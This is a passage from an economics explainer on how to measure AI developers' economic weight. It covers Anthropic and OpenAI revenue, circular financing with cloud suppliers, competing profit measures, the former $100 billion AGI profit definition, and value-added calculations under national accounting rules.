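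The $70.7 billion due in the first year is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualised compute expense in the third quarter and slightly more than its annualised revenue in that quarter, $67.8 billion. Anthropic can pay this from revenue only if revenue keeps growing, though it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Not all of the $70.7 billion will count as compute expense in the same year, because Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and a firm spreads the cost of equipment it owns over several years.

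Anthropic must pay part of the money whether or not it needs the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum at $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. These commitments contribute to the order backlogs that cloud companies report to shareholders, but Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity. Adding a cloud company's backlog to a developer's revenue would therefore mix future purchases with past sales and count some dollars twice.

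### What OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025

OpenAI has not published accounts, so the figures for its payments come from leaked documents that Zitron published in November 2025. They show OpenAI spending about $8.7 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud to run its models in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about $3.8 billion in all of 2024. Microsoft also received $866 million as its share of OpenAI's revenue in the same nine months. A source told the news site TechCrunch that this figure is net of what Microsoft passed back to OpenAI from its own sales of OpenAI's models.

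Together the two payments come to about $9.5 billion, or $12.7 billion over a full year at the same pace. The actual total for 2025 was probably higher, because OpenAI's use of Azure was growing and the figures leave out training. Only the Azure bill was for computing, since the revenue share depended on OpenAI's sales. Both payments became Microsoft's revenue, so adding the two companies' revenues would count that money twice.

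### When suppliers finance their customers

Microsoft was also one of OpenAI's largest investors. According to TechCrunch's source, OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits that Microsoft gave it as part of its investment, but paid mostly in cash to run its models. In this arrangement, known as *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products.

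Suppose a cloud company invests $10 in a developer, and the developer rents $10 of compute from it. The cloud company now has $10 of additional revenue and $10 of shares in the developer, and its cash is unchanged except for the cost of providing the compute. In effect, it has bought the shares with computing time, and no outside customer has paid for anything. The transaction is real, since the machines ran and the developer may have a better model, but the $10 of revenue does not show whether anyone wants to buy AI.

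Anthropic has a similar relationship with Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, between 2023 and 2025. Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and also provides a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute. Amazon's shares in Anthropic will carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

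Chip companies can help to finance purchases of their own chips without buying shares, by giving lenders a guarantee. Augment Pulse describes a debt deal of about $36 billion, in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would fund a separate company to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps to make those chips, would protect some of the lenders if the chips lost more value than expected. Augment Pulse found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

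Anthropic's accounts show that its compute expense exceeded its revenue by about $1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so investors' money had to cover part of that expense and all its other costs. In the first half of 2026, revenue exceeded compute expense by $7.3 billion, and Tully reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, so customers were by then paying for Anthropic's compute. Amazon's investments, including the optional $5 billion, total $13 billion, or 12 per cent of the $110 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Apart from anything it borrows from Amazon, Anthropic has to find the rest from customers and other investors.

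Zitron argues that the whole industry runs on this loop. According to daily.dev's summary of his argument, *AI's Circular Psychosis*, more than 90 per cent of demand for AI compute, and of AI revenue, flows through OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on continual funding from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with no real demand from outside. Epoch AI disputes the claim about compute. It analysed computing capacity and found that frontier developers do not use most AI compute, though it calls its estimates tentative and expects OpenAI and Anthropic's share to grow. This finding does not settle the claim about revenue, because a company such as Google can use its own chips without selling their capacity.

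Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the claim that outside demand is missing. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding 12 months, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. But the loop makes suppliers' results depend on a few developers. For instance, SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits SpaceX's AI business for its first profit as a public company. If Anthropic's customers spent less, SpaceX's AI revenue would be at risk too.

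### Double counting, circular financing and fictitious demand

Critics of AI revenue often confuse three problems. Double counting is a mistake in adding up firms' figures, and it can happen even when every firm's accounts are correct. Circular financing concerns where a buyer's money came from. Fictitious demand is revenue that a company reports for sales that never happened. The table gives an example of each, with the amount under three measures.

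| Example | Paid by outside customers | Summed revenue | Deduplicated revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Double counting: a customer's $100 passes through three firms | $100 | $190 | $100 |
| Circular financing: a host invests $30 in a developer, which spends it on training at that host | $0 | $30 | $0, or $30 if training counts as final spending |
| Fictitious demand: a developer books $30 for a service it gave away | $0 | $30 | $30 |

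Deduplication reliably fixes only double counting. If Exponential View counts training as Azhar describes, its $110 billion figure still includes training funded by suppliers. Any total built from company reports would also still include invented sales, because no other AI company made a matching payment that could be subtracted.

Zitron has accused OpenAI of inventing revenue. When OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was earning $2 billion a month, he suggested that it was counting free tokens (the units of text developers use to measure and charge for use) as revenue, though he said he had no proof. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* replies that reporting the value of free services as revenue would be a straightforward crime. Evans (2026) likewise dismissed the idea that AI revenue was made up, because that would be securities fraud.

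The risk of prosecution makes fraud less likely but does not rule it out. Published accounts are better evidence, and Anthropic's recognised revenue matches the run rates it had announced earlier, although its 2026 figures are still unaudited. OpenAI's revenue has had no comparable public check, so the case against fictitious demand is weaker for OpenAI, but Zitron has offered no evidence that demand there is fictitious.

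Genuine payments can also prove temporary. DeLong writes that nobody knows whether customers spend on generative AI because they find it useful now or because they want to be ready for later versions that might be. Both kinds of spending count as revenue today, but a company paying mainly to be ready could stop if later versions disappoint.

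## Profit as a measure of AI's economic weight

Profit is what remains of a developer's revenue after its costs, but accountants subtract different costs for different purposes. Anthropic's results for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, range from a surplus of $6.6 billion to a loss of $104 billion, depending on which costs are subtracted. Any rule that uses a profit threshold therefore has to define how profit is calculated.

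### Five results from one set of books

The figures below come from Sacra, except the adjusted profit, which comes from Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the amended prospectus.

| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Revenue | 33.2 | Everything customers paid for services delivered |
| Operating loss | −1.3 | Revenue minus all operating costs |
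| Adjusted operating profit | +4.1 | The same, without stock-based pay, non-cash donations and legal settlements |
| Operating cash flow | +6.6 | Cash that operations brought in, minus cash they used |
| Net loss | −104.0 | Everything, including changes in the value of financing instruments |

Operating costs came to $34.5 billion, of which $18.8 billion went to compute and $15.7 billion to staff, sales, donations and everything else. Training the next model counts as a current cost here, so the operating loss already includes it.

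The adjusted figure adds back about $5.4 billion, including a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Such a charge may not recur, so leaving it out gives a better idea of the usual business. Leaving out stock-based pay is harder to justify, because the shares replace some of the salary Anthropic would otherwise have to pay, and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

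Cash flow is higher still, because paying staff in shares uses no cash and customers who pay in advance add cash before the company can book the revenue. Tully reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of the year, which left free cash flow (operating cash flow minus such spending) of about $3.45 billion.

The net loss has little to do with selling AI. Anthropic raised part of its money through convertible notes. If an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into shares worth $100, and the shares then triple in value, accountants raise the company's liability to $300 and record a $200 loss, though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and revaluing the notes and similar instruments produced a paper loss of $94.3 billion. Other non-operating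 items added $8.5 billion to the net loss.

Anthropic's investors record the opposite entry, a gain. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the first-half net loss of $80 billion because of the notes and calls Anthropic profitable. He is right about the notes, but whether the company is profitable still depends on how one treats stock-based pay and donations.

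Revaluation makes net profit a particularly bad basis for a threshold. If the shares in the example fell back to their old price, the company would record a $200 gain. An AI developer with enough convertible notes could therefore report its largest ever net profit because investors lost confidence in it and its share price fell.

Operating profit avoids this problem, but it is still volatile. Anthropic lost $1.67 billion in the first quarter, earned $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to its short-term compute and the donation charges. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. Nolan reports that the adjusted margin fell from 19 per cent of revenue in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the third, although the adjusted profit rose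 slightly in dollars.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in 2026. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, the company had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, with about half of the costs going to Microsoft. The operating loss was $20.9 billion and the net loss was $60.4 billion. The revaluation of convertible instruments again explains most of the $39.5 billion difference between the two losses.

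OpenAI's operating loss was 160 per cent of revenue in 2025. It has since shrunk relative to revenue, but not in dollars. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion on $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and of $10.9 billion on $10 billion in the third. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion. The adjusted loss excludes stock-based pay, which reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

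| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.5 | −10.9 | −8.4 |
| Operating result including stock-based pay | −0.6 | about −13.5 | about −14.1 |

The last row is approximate because OpenAI may have left out other costs as well, and the two companies count partner sales differently. Even so, together they had revenue of about $108 billion a year and were losing money on either measure of operating profit. They would therefore have met a forecaster's threshold of $100 billion a year if it was set for revenue, but not if it was set for profit.

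### Gross margin on serving models

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. For an AI developer, the main direct cost is compute for inference (running a trained model to answer customers' requests). Research, training, marketing and most salaries are deducted later. In the bread economy, the baker has a gross margin of 57 per cent if flour is the only direct cost, but still loses $50.

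Anthropic's gross margin was −94 per cent in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on delivery for every dollar of sales, according to a report by The Information cited in Clouded Judgement's *In Defense of Model Lab Profitability* (2026). For 2025, Epoch AI uses a reported margin of 40 per cent to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers and another $4.1 billion on training. The prospectus gives this estimate some support, as it implies total compute expense of about $7.4 billion for 2025, close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. OpenAI's margin, by contrast, fell from 40 to 33 per cent in 2025 as its inference costs quadrupled, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*.

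Estimates of Anthropic's margin in 2026 differed widely before the prospectus came out. PitchBook (2026) put it at about 44 per cent in the second quarter. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated "over 70%", a figure that *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* discusses.

Anthropic's accounts do not separate the cost of serving its models from the cost of training them, but all its compute took 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter. Even if none of that had gone on training, compute costs would have left a margin of 52 per cent. PitchBook's estimate therefore looks too low, unless it also subtracted the cloud companies' share of sales. A margin of 70 per cent is possible, and would mean that delivery cost about $3.5 billion, leaving $2.1 billion of compute spending for training and other work.

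Sales through cloud platforms may explain much of the disagreement. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* describes a case in which a developer earns a margin of 72 per cent on the half of its sales that it serves from its own capacity, and 30 per cent on the half that it serves through the clouds. An analyst could therefore put the developer's margin at 72 per cent, 30 per cent or about 50 per cent, depending on whether they count the first half, the second half or all of its sales.

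Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in *Revenue per megawatt*, puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt, which implies margins of 70 to 80 per cent. This agrees with the SemiAnalysis estimate but comes from the same firm, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Can each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer can lose money every year even if every model it builds is profitable. Sam Altman of OpenAI has made similar claims. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) recounts Amodei's example of a company that spends $100 million training a model. While that model brings in $200 million, the company is already training a successor that costs about ten times as much.

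The table extends the example, assuming that each model takes a year to train, sells for one year and earns twice its training cost after subtracting the cost of serving it.

| Year | Earned by the current model, $ billion | Spent training the next, $ billion | Company's result, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 4, if training spending stops growing | 20 | 10 | +10 |

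Every model doubles its money, but the company's losses grow until the fourth year. If *C* is what the current model cost to train, *k* is what it earns per dollar of that cost, and *g* is how many times more the next model costs, then

```
company's result = (k − g) × C
```

The company loses money whenever *g*, the factor by which training costs grow, is larger than *k*, the multiple of its training cost that a model earns back. In the example *k* stays at 2, so the loss turns into a profit in the fourth year only because *g* falls from 10 to 1.

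*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* makes the same argument in terms of computing capacity. With a gross margin of 50 per cent, a developer can use half its compute to serve customers, and the revenue will also pay for the other half, which it can use for research. This works as long as total compute stays constant. But suppose the developer expects to need three times as much compute next year, and wants to use as much for research now as it will use for serving customers then. Half of next year's capacity is 1.5 times its total compute today, so research alone would need more compute than it has.

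The arithmetic is sound, but whether the argument describes real companies depends on *k*. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to estimate the relevant costs for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI does not report costs for each model, so they included everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025.

| OpenAI's business in the GPT-5 period | $ billion |
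|---|---:|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Compute for inference | 4 |
| Staff, excluding research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | 5 |

On these rounded figures, revenue exceeded inference costs by $2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimate the gross margin at about 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 45 per cent. The margin after other running costs was about −5 per cent, with a range of −30 to 10 per cent. That figure does not account for research costs or the share of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

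The $2 billion of gross profit is far below the $5 billion of research spending. In the formula above, *k* was about 0.4, so OpenAI would have lost money on this generation even if it had kept research spending flat. To earn back the $5 billion at the same rate, GPT-5 would have had to stay in front for ten months. It lasted four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

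The estimate of *k* is rough because the $5 billion includes experiments that will help later models and excludes research from before April 2025 that also helped GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues note that OpenAI spent 40 to 50 per cent of its inference compute on free users. If the cost of serving them counts as marketing, the gross margin on paying customers was 60 per cent or more, but the company's overall result is the same.

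Anthropic's 2026 accounts, published after this study, are more favourable to Amodei's argument. In the second quarter the company made an operating profit after paying for all current research and training, which is more than his argument requires. Its adjusted profit over nine months, also after research and training, was $4.1 billion, as large as Epoch AI's estimate of its total training costs for 2025. Models trained in 2026 brought in some of the money, so the profit does not measure exactly what the 2025 models earned. But the 2025 models very probably covered their training costs, unless one also counts all of Anthropic's stock-based pay against them.

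Sevilla and colleagues think AI companies could well become profitable, and compare them with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. More important for measuring AI's economic weight, a growing developer's profit depends heavily on *g*. A company that cancelled its next model could report a large profit within months while serving the same customers. A slowdown in AI investment might therefore push profits past a threshold meant to identify a breakthrough.

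### The $100 billion definition of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once used a profit threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on the threshold in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

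The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's ownership structure, not from an estimate of AGI's effect on the economy. At the time, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and Microsoft's rights to its technology did not extend to AGI. Tying the definition of AGI to the investors' maximum return protected Microsoft from losing access before it had been paid.

As reported, the definition refers to total profits, not profit per year. Anthropic would need almost 26 years to accumulate $100 billion of operating profit at the rate of its best quarter so far, or about ten years at the rate of its adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026. The words "able to generate" also cause difficulty, because a company could argue that its systems were able to earn $100 billion long before they had earned it.

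The companies have since changed the contract twice. In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement contained no profit figure.

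The April 2026 agreement removed that link as well, so OpenAI's technological progress no longer affects its payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Under the published terms, reaching $100 billion in profit would not trigger anything, and declaring AGI would not end the payments early.

### What profit shows about AI's impact

Profit is a good measure of what a developer can keep and reinvest. A company that pays for its next model out of sales can keep growing if investors lose interest, unlike one that depends on new funding. Operating cash flow measures this ability even better than operating profit does, because suppliers have to be paid in cash. Anthropic's operations produced $6.6 billion in cash over nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

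But companies can reinvest without making a profit as long as investors are willing to fund them. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Together, these sums are 22 times the cash its operations brought in between January and September. OpenAI has kept expanding despite losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

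Competition can also keep profit close to zero in an industry that produces a great deal. Dubach compares AI models with airlines, which made net profits of $36 billion between 1945 and 2000, a margin of 0.8 per cent, which implies sales of about $4.5 trillion. Under a threshold of $100 billion in total profit, 55 years of commercial flight would have counted as unimportant. Dubach expects AI developers to find it even harder than airlines to make a profit, since a customer can switch models by changing two lines of code. He also points to a freely available Chinese model, Qwen 3.5-35B, that matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and costs $0.10 per million input tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $3.00.

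This comparison may overstate the pressure. A model that does equally well on selected tests may be worse at long or unusual tasks. Anthropic's margins also rose between 2024 and 2026 despite cheap rivals. Sevilla and colleagues note that a market with few sellers often supports high profits and that developers can specialise, as Anthropic has done in coding. They also suggest that models which keep learning from a customer's work would be harder to replace.

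If developers do gain that kind of market power, profit will overstate their economic weight instead of understating it. Suppose the loss-making baker becomes the only one in town and raises the price of a loaf from $7 to $10, and sales fall from 100 loaves to 80. Revenue rises to $800 and the flour bill drops to $240. With other costs unchanged at $450, a $50 loss becomes a $110 profit, even though the town has a fifth less bread. Value added at current prices also rises, from $400 to $560. Statisticians can correct value added for the higher price, which would reveal the fall in output, but they have no comparable correction that would make profit a measure of output.

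In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated the share of the gains from new technology that innovators kept as Schumpeterian profits, which are profits from innovation above the normal return on capital. Using data on American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he found that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total gains. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

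Two estimates produce this low figure. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and their extra profits then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as rivals caught up, while the gains to society lasted. A simplified calculation shows how the two combine. If an innovation yields a constant benefit for ever and future dollars are discounted at 9 per cent a year, the innovator's share of the total is

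```
7% × 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%
```

Nordhaus's figure for the share of value that innovators keep is an average over half a century of innovations, most of them much less expensive to develop than a frontier AI model. AI developers might keep a larger share if only a few companies can afford the compute, or a smaller one if rivals catch up within months, as they did with GPT-5. His rate of erosion for innovators' profits, 20 per cent a year, would be slow compared with the GPT-5 period.

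A profit threshold is hard to interpret because the share of AI's gains that developers keep could vary widely. A forecaster might call AI transformative once developers earn $1 trillion a year in profit from innovation. If developers keep 2.2 per cent of the gains, AI would then be worth about $45 trillion a year to the economy. If they keep 7 per cent, it would be worth about $14 trillion, and if they have enough market power to keep half, only $2 trillion.

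## Calculating the value added of an AI developer

AI developers publish their revenue and profit but not their value added, so outsiders have to calculate it from their costs. Whether a trained model counts as an investment and whether the developer rents or owns its computers affect the result more than any figure missing from the accounts.

A hypothetical AI developer has $100 of revenue. It rents $60 of compute, using $35 of it to serve customers and $25 to train its next model. It buys $10 of other goods and services and pays its staff $35, of which $20 goes to researchers. It owes no production taxes and owns no equipment.

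| | Dollars |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Rented compute for serving customers | 35 |
| Rented compute for training | 25 |
| Other purchases | 10 |
| **Value added** | 30 |
| Pay | 35 |
| **Operating profit** | −5 |

The developer pays suppliers $70 of its $100 revenue, which leaves $30 of value added. Staff cost $35, so investors have to cover the remaining $5. Because the developer has no assets to depreciate, its gross operating surplus equals its operating profit of −$5.

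### Training as an investment

Suppose the bakery's staff build a new oven, using $25 of bought bricks and $20 of paid time. The oven isn't for sale, so it brings in no revenue, but the bakery has made something it will use for years. National accountants call this *own-account investment* and add the oven to the bakery's output. It has no sale price, so they normally value it at what it cost to make, $45.

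Like the oven, a trained model counts as output. The hypothetical developer spent $25 on training compute and $20 on research pay, so its model adds $45 to its output.

| Dollars | Training as a running cost | Training as an investment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Own-account investment | 0 | 45 |
| Gross output | 100 | 145 |
| Intermediate inputs | 70 | 70 |
| **Value added** | 30 | 75 |
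| Pay | 35 | 35 |
| Gross operating surplus | −5 | 40 |
| Operating profit in the company's accounts | −5 | −5 |

Value added rises by the full $45, not just the $20 of research pay, because output now also includes the $25 of training compute, which was already counted as an intermediate input. Revenue and operating profit don't change, because American accounting rules require companies to treat most research as a cost of the current year.

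A weakness of valuing a model at cost is that a failed training run adds as much to output as an equally expensive successful one. Under the SNA, the value of research also includes the cost of unsuccessful projects. On Epoch AI's figures, the research behind GPT-5 would have counted as about $5 billion of investment, although OpenAI earned only about $2 billion after inference costs while GPT-5 was its leading model. Expensive inputs also raise a model's measured value. If Anthropic used any of its high-priced short-term compute for training, the resulting model would look like a larger investment.

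A model also loses value as newer ones replace it. If the hypothetical developer spends $45 on training every year and each model lasts a year, depreciation is $45 and net value added is $30, the same as before the model was counted as an investment. If training costs instead triple every year, last year's model cost $15, so depreciation is $15 and net value added is $60. Counting models as investments therefore raises net value added most when training budgets are growing fast.

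AI models' short lives also make it harder to count their training as a fixed asset, because the SNA limits fixed assets to things that producers use for more than a year. GPT-5 led OpenAI's range for four months. Its training fits the definition less clearly than an oven does, but it could still qualify, since developers keep selling older models and reuse much of the research in later ones.

### What the national accounts count as investment

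The 1993 edition of the SNA began counting software as investment, and the 2008 edition added research and development (R&D). The United States made the two changes in 1999 and 2013. Korinek and McKelvey argue that training builds "model capital", an intangible asset that improves later answers, and that counting training as investment extends the logic of the 2008 edition. They suggest that statistical agencies give model capital its own category among intellectual property products, the group of assets that includes software and R&D.

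The 2025 edition makes a smaller change. *AI data and the update of the system of national accounts*, an IMF presentation, lists the AI recommendations endorsed for the new edition. One widens the definition of intellectual property products to cover the creation of intelligent systems that developers can sell or use in their own production. Another adds an "of which" line for AI under computer software, so that countries can report AI separately. This should make investment in models easier to see, but it won't necessarily increase measured total investment, since a model could already count as software or R&D.

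A bigger change is that the 2025 edition counts data that firms produce for their own use, provided it brings them a direct economic benefit. According to a table in *Data investment in the UK, 2024*, national accounts already capture investment in software, databases and R&D, but not in raw data. The UN Statistics Division's *Data Handbook* recommends that statisticians value this data separately and exclude it from the cost of anything else the firm makes for itself. If the invented developer spent $5 of its $45 on preparing training data, the accounts should show $5 of data and a $40 model, because a $45 model would count the $5 twice.

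In the United States, the BEA has published experimental estimates of own-account data as an asset. The BEA's *Research Spotlight* explains that counting this data as investment expands what the accounts recognise as production, and so changes value added. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the BEA's estimates add a modest 0.07 percentage points a year to measured economic growth from 2002 to 2024.

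The BEA's method for valuing own-account data could miss much of what an AI developer spends on training. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Recording of Data Outcomes*, the BEA estimates the payroll for producing data from the number of employees, their average wages and the share of their time spent on it, then multiplies that payroll by a markup to reach total production cost. The BEA also values own-account software by adding up costs.

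A markup works well when other costs are proportional to pay. The hypothetical developer spends $45 in total for every $20 of research pay, so the correct markup is 2.25. If statisticians used a markup of 1.5, taken from an industry that needs less computing, they would value the model at $30 instead of $45 and the developer's value added at $60 instead of $75. The R&D figures may be more accurate, because the BEA draws on a survey of companies' research spending.

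Official data suggest that little spending on AI training has been recorded as own-account software. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a series of BEA data, puts American investment in own-account software at $97.4 billion in 2024, up $4.4 billion from 2023. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute rose from about $37 billion to $90 billion in the same year. They assume that half of it goes to training and research, which implies that spending on these rose by about $27 billion. Even if that split is far off, most of the increase must have been recorded as something other than own-account software, or not recorded at all.

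### Renting or owning the computers

Suppose the developer now owns its computers. Instead of $60 in rent, it has $15 of purchased electricity and upkeep, $35 of depreciation and $10 of interest on the loan that paid for the machines. Only the $15 is an intermediate input, because value added includes depreciation and interest.

The table compares this developer with the one that rents. It assumes that the host has no staff and bought the same machines with the same loan.

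| Dollars | Developer that rents | Its host | The two together | Developer that owns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| Intermediate inputs | 70 | 15 | 85 | 25 |
| **Value added, training as a running cost** | 30 | 45 | 75 | 75 |
| **Value added, training as an investment** | 75 | 45 | 120 | 120 |
| Operating profit | −5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit after interest | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

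Owning the machines raises the developer's value added from $30 to $75, or from $75 to $120 if training counts as an investment. The model's value stays at $45 because the training run uses the same computing, whether the developer pays for it as rent or as electricity, depreciation and interest. (The figure of $75 appears for both the renter with investment and the owner without it only because the model and the machines each happen to account for $45.)

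The developer and its host together have $75 or $120 of value added, whoever owns the machines. Only this combined figure is suitable for measuring the size of the AI sector, because a single developer's value added depends partly on how much it does itself and how much it buys from suppliers.

Google is the clearest case of a developer that owns its hardware. According to Sacra, it trains and serves its Gemini models in its own data centres and on its own chips, called TPUs. If Gemini had the same revenue and costs as the invented developer, Google's value added from it would be two and a half times that of a rival that rented its hardware but gave the same customers the same answers. A ranking by value added would therefore mainly reflect the difference in chip ownership.

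Combining Google's value added with that of Anthropic, which rents computers from Google, would remove this distortion. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish separate accounts for Gemini, so outsiders can't distinguish Gemini's value added from that of search, advertising or the rest of the cloud business.

Anthropic is moving partway towards Google's position by buying the chips for some of the data centres it uses. Chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully. Nolan reports that the company calls its dedicated infrastructure "Anthropic Direct" and expects it to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

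In the invented example, $45 of the $60 rent covers depreciation and capital cost. If equipment accounts for 80 per cent of that, a developer that bought the equipment and rented only the building would raise its value added by $36, from $30 to $66, and lower its host's by the same amount. The actual shift would probably be larger, because chips lose value faster than buildings and so make up more of the annual cost than of the purchase price.

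Leased chips are harder to classify. Sacra notes that Anthropic has agreed to lease Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. Rent on an ordinary lease is an intermediate input. But if the lease passes most of the risks and rewards of ownership to the user, the SNA treats the user as the owner, as though it had bought the chips with a loan. For the same chips and the same monthly payment, the invented developer's value added could therefore be $30 under an ordinary lease or $66 if it is treated as the owner.

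### Shares, donations and free users

Suppose the invented developer pays $20 of its $35 wage bill in shares. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay, becomes $15. Its value added is still $30, because the SNA counts shares given to employees as pay, and how a firm pays its staff doesn't affect what it buys from suppliers. Adding the adjusted profit of $15 to the full wage bill of $35 would wrongly give $50, because it counts the shares twice. Value added is either the unadjusted profit plus the full wage bill (−$5 + $35) or the adjusted profit plus the wages not paid in shares ($15 + $15).

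Paying staff in shares matters more when training counts as an investment, because researchers' pay is part of the model's cost. The US wage survey that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses to value data excludes stock bonuses. The same method would understate the payroll behind a model whose researchers were paid mostly in shares, and would probably also apply too low a markup.

Donations lower a company's profit but not its value added, because a gift to charity transfers income and the company receives no input in return. If the invented developer gave away $4, its operating profit would fall from −$5 to −$9, but its value added would stay at $30. Anthropic recorded a charge in the third quarter for matching employees' donations, so calculating its value added means adding that charge back to operating profit.

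Free users lower both profit and value added. National accountants value a company's market output at what customers pay, so answers to free users add nothing to output, but the compute rented to produce them still counts as an intermediate input. If free users took 40 per cent of serving compute, the low end of Sevilla and colleagues' range for OpenAI, the invented developer would spend $14 of its $35 serving bill on them. If it shut down the free service and kept all its paying customers, its value added would rise from $30 to $44, even though fewer people would be using AI.

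Value added is limited as a measure of AI's impact because it doesn't capture the benefits of free use. Revenue has the same limitation, since free use brings in none, but it doesn't fall when a developer serves more free users, as value added can.

### Anthropic's value added in 2026

Neither Anthropic nor any statistical office has published the company's value added. The estimates below are original calculations based on the accounts in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as Sacra and others have reported them. They begin by treating training as a running cost.

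Subtracting compute expense of $18.8 billion from revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 leaves $14.4 billion. This is a ceiling, because Anthropic also buys many other things. (If the compute expense includes some depreciation of Anthropic's own equipment, the ceiling should be slightly higher.)

Working upwards from the operating loss gives a much lower figure. This method requires Anthropic's total pay, which is available in two parts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half. Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) gives $1.7 billion for the third quarter, or about $107,000 per employee per month. The $2 billion donation charge comes from the prospectus passage that Rijo quotes.

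| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Operating loss | −1.3 |
| Pay, including shares | +4.9 |
| Matching of employees' donations | +2.0 |
| **Value added before depreciation and production taxes** | 5.6 |

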